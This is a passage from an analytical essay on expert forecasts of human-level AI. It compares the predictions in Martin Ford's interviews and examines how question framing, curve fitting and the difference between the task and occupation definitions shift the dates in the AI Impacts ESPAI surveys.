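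Events between 2013 and 2018 don't easily explain the difference. Bostrom told Ford that progress had been faster than expected. In his 2014 book he had written that a machine might beat the best Go players in about a decade if progress continued at its recent rate, but one did so within two years. Such progress should have led experts to predict earlier dates. Ford suggested that researchers become more pessimistic after decades in the field, but the most-cited researchers surveyed in 2013 were also older than the average academic.

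### Why some expected it soon and others late

Kurzweil's case for 2029 rests on exponential growth. His favourite example is the project to read the human genome. After seven years it had finished 1% of the work, and critics concluded that the rest would take centuries. But the amount finished was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1% into more than 100%. According to Kurzweil, the project ended seven years later. He thinks researchers who expect AGI in a hundred years make the same mistake as the critics. He also accuses them of "engineer's pessimism", his term for judging the whole field by their slow progress on their own hard problem.

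Ford objected that AGI seemed to need new ideas as well as faster computers. Kurzweil replied that ideas build on one another, so software improves exponentially too. He cited a study in which President Obama's scientific advisers examined about a dozen engineering problems. Over ten years, hardware had improved roughly a thousandfold, and software had improved by more than that on every problem.

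The weakness of the genome example is that the biologists knew how long the genome was and could tell when they had read 1% of it, while intelligence has no such measure. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that Brooks also used the figure of 1%, for how far AI had come toward human intelligence. If that first 1% took the 62 years from 1956 to 2018, the rest would take another 6,000 years at a steady pace, or seven years if progress doubled every year. Brooks' date of 2200 would fit a doubling about every 27 years. Two people could agree on how far AI had come and still disagree by more than a century about when human-level AI would arrive.

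Kurzweil also told Ford that experts were moving toward his view. He said the consensus was about 50 years at the 2006 Dartmouth conference and had fallen to 20 or 30 years (2038 to 2048) by 2018. Neither figure fits the published results well. Most of the Dartmouth voters chose "more than 50 years" or "never", and 14 of the 18 guesses in Ford's book are later than 2048.

Brooks told Ford that no AI system yet remembered its experiences, understood that today was a different day from yesterday, or worked towards long-term goals. He called each one "an idiot savant living in a sea of now". He also said robots lacked dexterity. He had recently put together some IKEA furniture, which he estimated took about 200 different feats of dexterity. He thought that a team working for months might get one of his company's robots to do a rough version of one of them.

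He also had a rule of thumb that a new technology takes about 30 years to get from a laboratory demonstration to a practical product. A car had driven itself on a German motorway in 1987, but in 2018 nobody could yet buy a fully self-driving one. This rule alone does not explain his estimate of 2200, because even if the first demonstration of AGI had been decades away in 2018, a product could have followed well before the end of the century. The rest of the delay comes from his belief that basic research had stalled. He said people who claimed to be advancing AGI were repeating work that the AI pioneer John McCarthy had discussed in the 1960s.

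In 2019 Brooks also argued that an AI with all human abilities must be able to drive, so it can't arrive before self-driving cars do. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected such cars to spread onto the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that Ford's experts were, on average, "wildly optimistic".

The first step is sound, but only if AGI is defined to include physical skills. The conclusion is much weaker. Urmson's range ends in 2069, 30 years before Ford's mean, so Brooks has to assume that general intelligence is much harder than driving. One of his readers said that Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by decades of expansion. Brooks answered that these would work only in limited areas, and that a car able to go anywhere was still 30 to 50 years off. If the reader understood Urmson correctly, part of the 30 to 50 years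 was the time needed to build and sell cars, which doesn't help predict when a machine will first be able to do something.

Russell thought it "quite futile" to give a date. He said the missing breakthroughs had "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines", so nobody could predict them by extending a trend. One was a way for machines to turn what they read into knowledge they could reason with. Another was planning over long periods. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero looked 20 or 30 steps ahead, whereas typing a paragraph takes tens of millions of signals to the muscles. People plan in large units, such as "write another chapter", and fill in the details later. Russell said researchers did not yet know how to get machines to invent such units themselves.

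Russell explained why he would not guess by telling a story from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading figure in the field, said in a speech that nobody would ever extract energy from atoms. The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, became annoyed, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell put the time between Rutherford's prediction and Szilard's idea at about 16 hours.

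The story is a good warning against confident late dates, but Russell picked it because the breakthrough came quickly. For each such breakthrough, there may be several problems that experts said would never be solved and that remain unsolved. Only the idea came quickly, since the first reactor did not run until 1942. At most, the story is a reason to spread one's probabilities over many years. When pressed, Russell said that he expected AGI within his children's lifetime, because so many able people were working on it and researchers could at least describe what was missing.

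LeCun was less sure that they could. He said the next task was to get machines to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do. That might take two years to solve and another ten to make useful, or it might take 20. But this was only the first mountain, and "we don't know how many mountains are behind it". He thought AGI might take 50 years or 100. David Ferrucci, who had led the team behind IBM's quiz-winning program Watson, by contrast saw no need to wait for an enormous breakthrough, because he believed people already knew how to build a machine that understands language. He thought it needed investment and engineering, and he expected results "within the next decade or so".

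### Whether deep learning would be enough

Many of the interviewees also disagreed about deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data and was behind most of the recent progress. Axios reports that few of them expected it to reach human-like intelligence on its own. Marcus wanted to combine it with older methods that store facts and rules as explicit symbols. He described an experiment in which a deep learning system recognised a banana, but reported a toaster with great confidence after researchers put a psychedelic sticker of a toaster next to it. Any person could see that it was a banana with an odd sticker beside it. Russell similarly argued that a machine would have to reason from knowledge to build a factory, because nobody has billions of examples to train a network on.

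Hinton thought such hybrids were a mistake. He compared their supporters to car makers who admit that electric motors are good and then use one to inject petrol into the old engine. He thought people who had spent their careers on symbolic AI were trying to "hang on to the view they already have".

One might expect those who thought that deep learning was enough to give the earliest dates, but the interviews don't bear this out.

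| Interviewee | When | View of deep learning in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2029 | Favours neural networks, arranged in a hierarchy |
| Ferrucci | Within a decade or so | Useful, but machines also need logic and dialogue |
| Marcus | 2030 with great luck, more likely 2050, at worst 2130 | Useful, but machines also need symbols |
| Russell | In his children's lifetime | Only one part of what is needed |
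| Hinton | 10 to 100 years, for a two-hour Turing test | Neural networks are the way forward |
| LeCun | Perhaps 50 or 100 years | Neural networks, with a new way of learning by observation |
| Brooks | 2200 | Something else will be driving progress within ten years |

Ferrucci and Marcus wanted to add other methods to neural networks, and both gave earlier dates than LeCun, who thought neural networks might eventually need little built-in structure. Hinton gave a range wide enough to cover almost everyone else's date, though he later shortened it a great deal. The dates seem to have depended less on views about methods than on whether a person thought the remaining problems had already been identified, as Ferrucci did and LeCun did not.

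Some of these statements are hard to match with the anonymous list. Marcus called 2050 "more likely", yet none of the 18 guesses is 2050. Ferrucci spoke of a decade or so, yet the earliest guess other than Kurzweil's is 18 years away. Either man may have been among the five who declined, or may have named a later year when Ford asked for a 50% chance. Ferrucci may also have meant only a machine that understands language, which is less than Ford meant by AGI.

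## Asking for a year or for a probability: the 2016 survey experiment

Müller and Bostrom asked people to name the year by which human-level AI would have a given probability of arriving, and so did Ford. In 2016 the organisers of the first ESPAI asked a random half of their respondents this fixed-probabilities question and asked the other half how likely human-level AI was to arrive by set dates, so the survey also tested the effect of wording.

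### The design and the headline date

Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS (then NIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the topic. The respondents had started their PhDs 8.6 years earlier on average, compared with 11.1 years for a sample of non-respondents, and had fewer citations. These differences probably had little effect on the HLMI dates, since the survey found no clear link between those dates and seniority. They also could not cause a difference between two random halves of the respondents.

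The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years (2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (2061). For FAOL, which only some respondents were asked about, the 50% date was much later. Both figures average over the two framings.

In the questionnaire that AI Impacts (2022) used for the second wave, the two versions of the HLMI question differ little. Both tell people to assume that science continues without major disruption. One then asks "How many years until you expect" a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing, while the other asks "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years.

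The 2016 paper gives the dates in the second version as 10, 25 and 50 years. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results, they were 10, 20 and 50 years for most milestones, and a typo changed the 50 to 40 in the HLMI question. Later waves kept the 40 to keep the results comparable, so nobody in the fixed-years half has ever given a probability for HLMI more than 40 years ahead.

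### How far apart the two halves were

In the 2016 survey, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Their median answers were 15, 40 and 100 years. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their median answers were 1%, 10% and 30%. The chance of HLMI within 40 years therefore came out at 50% when respondents named years and 30% when they named probabilities.

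Expressing that gap in years requires the date at which the fixed-years half would have reached 50%. Grace and colleagues plot a combined curve for each framing but don't state in the text when either curve reaches 50%. A gamma curve fitted to the fixed-years half's three median probabilities reaches 50% after roughly 60 years, about 20 years later than the other half's median.

The paper also uses a regression to estimate the effect of the framing, holding region, gender, citations and seniority constant. By this estimate, answers from the fixed-years half put a 50% chance of HLMI about 1.4 times as far away as answers from the other half. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost no difference to nearly double, so the 2016 HLMI answers alone would be fairly weak evidence of a framing effect.

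The later waves had more respondents, and people who named years again gave earlier forecasts than people who named probabilities. In 2022, the combined forecast was 29 years for people who named years and 46 for people who named probabilities (Grace 2022). In 2023, the figures were 17 and 34, according to Grace and colleagues. The 2016 row in the table uses the medians above, while the other rows use combined curves.

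| Wave | Wait for a 50% chance, fixed probabilities | Wait for a 50% chance, fixed years | Gap | Both halves combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 years | About 60 years | About 20 years | 45 years |
| 2022 | 29 years | 46 years | 17 years | 37 years |
| 2023 | 17 years | 34 years | 17 years | 24 years |

Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted wait for human-level AI fell by 12 years in both halves of the sample, which was less than the gap between the halves. Someone who compared a 2022 poll that asked for years (2051) with a 2023 poll that asked for probabilities (2057) would have concluded that experts now expected human-level AI later, although both groups' forecasts had moved much earlier.

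The same caution applies to older surveys. AI Impacts points out that the 2016 question most like the earlier ones is the fixed-probabilities one, so earlier results should be compared with its median, about 2056, rather than the headline 2061. That is still later than in most earlier surveys, which often used definitions that were easier to meet. The most-cited authors surveyed by Müller and Bostrom, who had to name years, expected to wait 37 years. If the 2016 ratio of 1.4 had held for them too, asking for probabilities would have produced about 52 years, or 2065 instead of 2050.

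### Narrower milestones

The 2016 respondents also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, with each person asked about four. Measured by when each half's median answer reached 50%, the fixed-years half gave later dates for 23 tasks, the same dates for six and earlier dates for three. For writing a high-school history essay that would get good grades, the medians were 7 years in one half and 20 in the other. For beating the best Go players after practising on no more games than those players had played, the medians were 8.5 years and about 40.

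The three tasks that respondents who named probabilities expected to reach a 50% chance sooner were transcribing speech, assembling Lego sets and producing a song that could pass for one of Taylor Swift's. For two of these, the usual gap reappears at higher probabilities. Those who named years gave the Lego task a 90% chance within 15 years, but those who named probabilities gave it 85% within 20. The gap also reappears for five of the six tasks on which the two groups agreed at 50%. In general, those who named probabilities spread the probability over a longer period.

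The difference can be very large for whole occupations. Respondents asked for a year gave a 50% chance that machines could replace AI researchers within 50 years, while those asked for a probability gave a 10% chance. Adamczewski compared answers about shop assistants in the 2023 data. Among respondents asked for probabilities by fixed years, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. About 85% of those asked for a year put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier, so a typical answer to the first question would have been unusually late for the second.

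Expertise in AI doesn't seem to be the cause. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, showed the same tendency when the organisers tested the questions on them.

### What the curve fitting adds

The combined dates depend on a step that respondents never see, the fitting of a gamma curve to their three answers. For any choice of its shape *k* and scale *θ*, the curve gives a probability *F*(*t*) that the milestone arrives within *t* years. If a respondent's three answers are the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ at the times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

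(*F*(*t*₁) − *p*₁)² + (*F*(*t*₂) − *p*₂)² + (*F*(*t*₃) − *p*₃)²

The procedure is the same for both framings, but it has different points to work with. Suppose that a respondent expects slow progress at first and then a burst between 40 and 50 years from now:

| Years from now | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her probability of HLMI by then | 3% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |

If the organisers ask her for years, she answers 20, 50 and 90. The gamma curve that best fits these answers has a shape of about 3.4 and a scale of about 16. It gives probabilities of roughly 8%, 51% and 89% at those three dates and crosses 50% after 49 years, which is very close to her real view.

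If they ask her for probabilities, she answers 3%, 10% and 30%. A curve with a shape of about 2.1 and a scale of about 34 fits these almost perfectly. But it reaches 50% only after 60 years, because her answers stop at 40 years and don't reflect the burst she expects afterwards. Her answers to the two versions of the question are consistent, but the analysis still puts her 50% year 11 years later under one framing than under the other.

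The error can also go the other way. Someone else might give HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40, but expect progress after that to be so slow that the chance reaches 50% only after 80 years. A gamma curve fitted to the three probabilities crosses 50% after about 64 years. That is about 16 years too early, and the error would narrow the gap between the framings.

This matters for the real data because many of the fixed-years dates are extrapolations. In 2016, the median respondent in that half gave a probability of only 30% by the last date on the form. By 2023 the median had risen to 50% at 40 years, but many people's 50% years still fell after the last date they had answered about.

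The gamma curves also fit some answers badly for people who named years, though this hardly affects the 50% year. Adamczewski found that when a curve badly missed one of their three answers, it was always the one for 10% or 90%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which is odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, or about 7,000 to 1. The formula above treats this as a miss of only ten percentage points. Adamczewski recommends measuring error with log loss instead, which penalises such misses near 0% and 100% much more heavily.

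However, the fit can't be the main source of the gap, because the gap already appears in the raw answers. In 2023, the median answer was a 50% chance within 20 years among people who named years, and a 30% chance within 20 years among people who named probabilities.

The analysts give the two framings equal weight when they average the curves, so the combined curve crosses 50% somewhere between the two halves' dates, but not necessarily midway. In 2023 it crossed after 24 years, where one half's curve was as far above 50% as the other's was below it. This gave the widely reported date of 2047, while the two halves' own dates were 2040 and 2057.

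### Possible causes

Psychologists have found several habits of judgment that could make people's answers depend on the form of the question. The ESPAI surveys were not designed to test any of them, but the habits lead to different predictions for near and distant milestones, so the 2016 medians can provide evidence against some of them.

One is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

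The dates on the fixed-years form could act in the same way, especially if people assume that the organisers chose sensible ones. Anchoring on 10, 20 and 50 years would make forecasts later for a milestone that someone expects in five years and earlier for one that she expects in 50. The data show later forecasts for near milestones, but not earlier ones for distant milestones. People who named years put the 50% date more than 20 years away for three tasks: proving publishable theorems, matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition and writing a bestseller. The fixed-years half's answers implied later dates for all three. Anchoring may contribute to the gap for near milestones, but it can't be the general explanation.

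Spreading probability evenly over the options has the same difficulty. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed some of the reasons, people should have moved the probability of those reasons to "all other problems", but they moved far too little and gave too much to the reasons that remained. People seem to start from an even split over whatever options they see.

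On the HLMI form, the dates divide the future into four periods: the first 10 years, the next 10, the 20 after that, and everything later. An even split would put 25% in each period, giving answers of 25%, 50% and 75% for the three dates. The actual medians were lower, at 1%, 10% and 30% in 2016 and 10%, 30% and 50% in 2023. A pull towards an even split would therefore have raised the medians and narrowed the gap.

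Respondents certainly round their answers, as Ford's interviewees did. In 2023, the half who gave years had medians of 5, 20 and 50 years, and the half who gave probabilities had medians of 10%, 30% and 50%. But rounding to the nearest 10% changes an answer by at most five points, which is too little to explain the 20-point gap between the two halves at the 20-year mark. Rounding years can change an answer more, since someone who thinks in steps of 20, 50 and 100 may move her date by a decade or more, but there is no obvious reason why this should usually make the date earlier.

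Some people may also have misread the question. A respondent who takes "in 40 years" to mean the period between the second date and the third will leave out the probability she has already given to earlier years. Her answer will then be too low, and her curve will put the event too late. In 2023, 196 participants gave at least one set of answers in which the probability fell over time, and seven of them also gave probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, as if they were dividing 100% among separate periods. The analysts removed those answers, but they couldn't spot a misreading that produced rising numbers, such as 10%, 20% and 30%. Misreading can't explain the typical answers for tasks expected soon, where the medians add up to far more than 100%, but it remains a possible explanation for HLMI.

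A future survey could easily settle some of this by asking one random group about 10, 20 and 40 years ahead and another about 20, 50 and 100. If respondents anchor on the dates or spread their probabilities evenly across them, the two groups' curves would differ. No ESPAI wave has varied the dates for the same milestone.

### Very small probabilities

The typical ESPAI respondent was willing to give answers close to 0% or 100%. The median chance that machines could replace AI researchers within ten years was 0%, and for 12 of the 32 tasks the median chance within 50 years was 99% or more. People might also avoid such answers, which would make forecasts in the fixed-years half later for near milestones and earlier for distant ones.

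The opposite habit fits the distant milestones better. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. A respondent asked how likely HLMI is within ten years can dismiss the idea by answering 0% or 1%, while one asked for the year by which it has a 10% chance must imagine how it could come early. This is a guess about how respondents think, and the survey data can't confirm it.

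The institute's own research shows how unstable estimates of such small probabilities can be. In a study published in 2023, it asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, it first showed people the odds of some unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, points out that the first median is 750,000 times the second, and argues that wording could also have a large effect on answers to the institute's AI surveys.

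Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP report, replied that Bouchard was confusing the effect of phrasing with the special difficulty of measuring tiny probabilities. He agreed that framing matters and said LEAP was testing it. His distinction seems right for the 50% year, where nobody has to choose between one in a thousand and one in a million. It is less reassuring for the early part of the curve, where many HLMI answers are 1% or less. The follow-up also changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which mattered more. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might apply to their AI researchers to some extent, although expertise and training with numbers might reduce it.

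### Which answers to trust

Grace and colleagues averaged the answers from the two framings because they found "no clear guidance" in earlier research on which gives more accurate forecasts. Averaging is reasonable if neither framing is known to be better, but the errors cancel only if the truth lies about halfway between the two answers. The answers could also be both too early or both too late.

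Some later evidence favours asking people for a quantity rather than a probability. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. In one format, participants named the values that matched fixed probabilities. In the other, they divided 100% among fixed ranges of values. Each person answered the same questions in a first and a last survey, with the formats swapped. People's accuracy was more consistent between the two surveys for forecasts with fixed probabilities (a correlation of 0.58) than for forecasts with fixed ranges (0.26).

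This shows that fixed probabilities are better for identifying good forecasters. It doesn't show that they make forecasts more accurate, and it concerns questions that resolved within months. Part of the advantage may come from the scoring, since simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest that the probability scores bunch together when events turn out as expected. The fixed-probabilities format also confused some participants, who gave values that went down when they should have gone up.

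The gap between the framings does not appear in every survey of AI researchers. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used both framings in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system with subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel, would exist. Researchers who named years gave median dates of 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. Those who named probabilities gave medians of 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. Dreksler and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's answers to estimate the year at which that person's probability reached 50%. With researchers and the public combined, these years did not differ significantly between the framings.

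The raw answers look less reassuring. Researchers asked to name years put the chance at 90% by 2100, while those asked about fixed years put it at 70%, a gap in the same direction as in the ESPAI surveys. For 2034 the difference seems to run the other way, since a straight line between the first group's dates for 10% and 50% gives only 18% in that year. The fixed-years answers again form a flatter curve, but here that doesn't clearly change the date for a 50% chance. The people who named years also couldn't answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues warn may have made those forecasts too early. This matters more here than for most questions, because the researchers on average saw a 29% chance that no AI system would ever have subjective experience, and anyone who puts that chance above 10% can't truthfully name a year for 90%.

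## Tasks or occupations: the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023

The combined forecast in the 2023 ESPAI gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task (HLMI) by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation (FAOL) until 2116. Asking about occupations instead of tasks therefore moved the date for human-level AI by 69 years, compared with 17 years for asking for probabilities instead of years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys show the same kind of gap between tasks and occupations, and nobody has fully explained it.

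### Who took part

For the 2022 wave, AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, while the other half were assigned to a different survey. Between June and August, 738 people (17%) replied. In 2023 AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had published at those two conferences, at ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. It found email addresses for 20,066 researchers, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. This was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. Grace and colleagues published the two waves together in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, nearly two years after they released the 2023 results as a preprint.

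In 2023, AI Impacts tested the effect of payment by offering $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen people and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including those first offered nothing. Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it in 2023, compared with 73% in 2022.

To check whether some groups were less likely to reply, the team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people from Asia were 84% as likely.

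These imbalances affect the dates only if the people who didn't respond would have answered differently. Most of the characteristics showed no significant link with the HLMI forecasts, but respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question and whose region is known. Raising their share to correct for their lower response rate would make the forecast earlier by less than a year.

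Few respondents specialized in predicting when something like HLMI would arrive. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about it, and the typical respondent took about 16 minutes to complete the whole survey.

### The same event, decades apart

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% year | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% year | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% year | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
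| FAOL, 50% year | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap at 50% | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

Two of these dates appear elsewhere with slightly different values. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 survey's date for FAOL as 2138 in a table and 2136 in their text, and AI Impacts first published the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, before it improved its data cleaning.

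The definitions of HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same. HLMI requires machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL requires the same for every occupation. Both definitions include an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption. The FAOL definition even uses "task" to mean an occupation, since it requires that machines could "carry out the task" better and more cheaply in any occupation.

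Since an occupation is a task or a bundle of tasks, HLMI should bring FAOL with it. One might object that a job is more than its parts, because somebody has to decide what to do next and fit the pieces together. But deciding and fitting together are tasks too. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and for any year *t* a consistent forecaster should have

P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*).

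FAOL could arrive earlier, because a machine might be the better surgeon overall while remaining worse than people at one small part of the job, and because some tasks belong to no occupation. A gap between the two dates would therefore be reasonable if FAOL's were the earlier one.

The gap doesn't come from the way the analysts fitted and averaged the curves, because it is just as plain in the answers people typed in. Adamczewski lists the medians for 2023:

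| Median answer, 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

About 85% of the respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the question about tasks, put it within 50 years. The typical answer for FAOL, the question about occupations, was 70 years, which would have been among the latest 15% or so of the HLMI answers.

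### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap." They can rule out a difference between the respondents, because AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random and the groups should have held much the same views. But random assignment also meant that nobody answered both questions, so no respondent had the chance to notice the contradiction.

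Apart from their definitions, the questions differ in that only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Anyone who expects a war or a collapse to interrupt research should therefore give a later date for FAOL, but this can explain only part of the gap. By Adamczewski's figures, the FAOL curve is at 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve has just passed 50%. If disruption were the only difference, respondents would have to give it a chance of at least 60% by 2051. By 2110 the curves are at 50% and 80%, which implies a chance of less than 40%. The chance that a disruption has occurred can't fall over time, so the two figures are inconsistent unless most respondents expected a disaster by mid-century and then a recovery.

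In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest two misreadings they had come across while testing questions on volunteers, who took the survey and thought aloud. One is that people may picture an occupation as including physical work, but a "task" for a machine intelligence as something done on a computer.

The other 2023 forecasts make this unlikely to be the main cause. Respondents gave an even chance that a machine could install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, and that one could research and write a good machine learning paper within 19. Remembering that physical work counts should therefore not turn an answer of 24 years into one of 93. The survey also asked the FAOL group to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common kind of answer was computer and mathematical work (91 replies), which is close to the respondents' own, followed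 by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). No manual trade made the top five, though healthcare involves plenty of physical work. Healthcare and management also depend on dealing with people, which may have made some respondents doubt that a machine could ever do the whole job.

The other misreading is to take FAOL as a forecast of adoption, meaning that machines will actually have replaced the workers. The name encourages this, since "full automation of labor" sounds like a state of the economy. Even professional readers have made the mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the opposite of what respondents were told. (RAND discloses that language models wrote most of the first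 draft and that its researchers checked it, so the slip may have begun with a machine.)

The FAOL and HLMI curves are 10 years apart at the 10% mark and 69 years apart at the 50% mark, so respondents didn't all add the same number of years for adoption. The gaps fit better with respondents having read the FAOL question in different ways. Adamczewski found that FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 are polarised, with one large cluster of respondents giving a probability near zero and another giving one near 100%. The HLMI answers show no such split. Perhaps some of the FAOL group answered much as they would have answered the HLMI question, while others imagined a world in which nobody has a job. The same pattern could also come from disagreement about whether the last few occupations will ever be automated, and the data can't distinguish the two explanations.

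The remaining possible explanation is the earlier questions. Before dating FAOL, respondents in that group estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automatable, then named the occupation they expected to be last and dated that too. Someone who has just written that novelists' work won't be automatable for 80 years can hardly say that all occupations will be automatable in 20. The HLMI group wasn't asked these questions first, so when asked about "every task" they may have thought of typical tasks and forgotten the hardest ones.

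Forecasts for FAOL seem to move with forecasts for the hardest job that people can think of, and the changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys fit this account. Among people who named years, the typical wait for the last occupation fell by about 32 years and the wait for FAOL by about 38, while the wait for HLMI fell by 12.

Yet the order of the questions can't fully explain the contradiction, which appears before respondents have thought about the last occupation. In the combined 2023 forecasts, surgeons and AI researchers both become automatable later than HLMI, the point at which machines can do everything. Thinking of a particular job, with all its awkward parts, may be enough to make the forecast date decades later.

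If so, the FAOL answers could be better considered than the HLMI answers, since a question about "all" or "every" requires respondents to find the hardest case. The FAOL dates could also be too late, because it is easier to think of an obstacle than to imagine the invention that removes it. AI Impacts could learn a good deal by asking some respondents about FAOL without the other occupations, and by having others list the hardest tasks before they estimate when HLMI will arrive.

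Grace and colleagues also estimated a date in a third way, by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. If it had covered a quarter in five years, the whole distance would take 20 years at a constant pace. The median was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Most respondents also said that progress had sped up, which would shorten the time needed. But the areas they named, such as speech recognition or reinforcement learning, don't together cover everything humans can do, as the team acknowledges. Human-level performance in a typical area of AI research is much less demanding than either HLMI or FAOL.

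### One date instead of two

In his reanalysis of the 2023 data, Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and merges the answers. He worries about how people use the results. The survey's abstract gives both dates, but of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey, seven reported a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, 2047, and one gave both.

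He therefore pools the answers. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so he draws repeatedly from the FAOL answers until the two sets carry equal weight. He also replaces the gamma curve with a more flexible one and the mean of the probabilities with the median.

| 2023 data | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
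| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation of the FAOL date by the original method gives 2110, where Grace and colleagues have 2116.)

Pooling accounts for almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073. When he keeps HLMI and FAOL apart, his method gives 50% years very similar to the published ones. Using the median matters more at the ends of the curve. The pooled 80% year is 2103, slightly earlier than the 2110 for HLMI alone, even though adding the late FAOL answers should make it later. With the mean, a minority of respondents whose estimates stay near zero for centuries can keep the combined probability below 80% until 2843, whereas the median ignores how far below the middle those estimates are.

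Whether it should ignore them is a hard question. Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which does the reverse and gives extreme views more weight. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). For two people, the method multiplies their odds, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. If one person gives a 10% chance and the other 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean hardly changes, at 5.05%, but the geometric method drops to 1.0%.

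This method is attractive if people who say 0.1% really mean it. It fails in this survey because many respondents' curves are at 0% or 100% in almost any year, and a single zero makes the whole group's answer zero. Adamczewski got it to work only by capping the extreme answers, and then the result depended on the cap. Raising every answer below 10% to 10% and lowering every answer above 90% to 90% gave roughly the same result as the ordinary mean. He finds this odd in a survey that asks people directly for their 10% and 90% years.

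The change Adamczewski is surest about is to how the charts show disagreement, and it doesn't affect any of the forecast dates. In the published charts, the narrow band around the combined curve measures how precisely the survey has estimated the average. A casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion, but a band containing 95% of the individual curves would fill nearly the whole chart. Adamczewski shades the middle half instead. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, the middle half of respondents ranges from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, which means that a quarter of the experts thought it practically impossible by then and another quarter thought it more likely than not. For 2103, the range is 25% to 100%.

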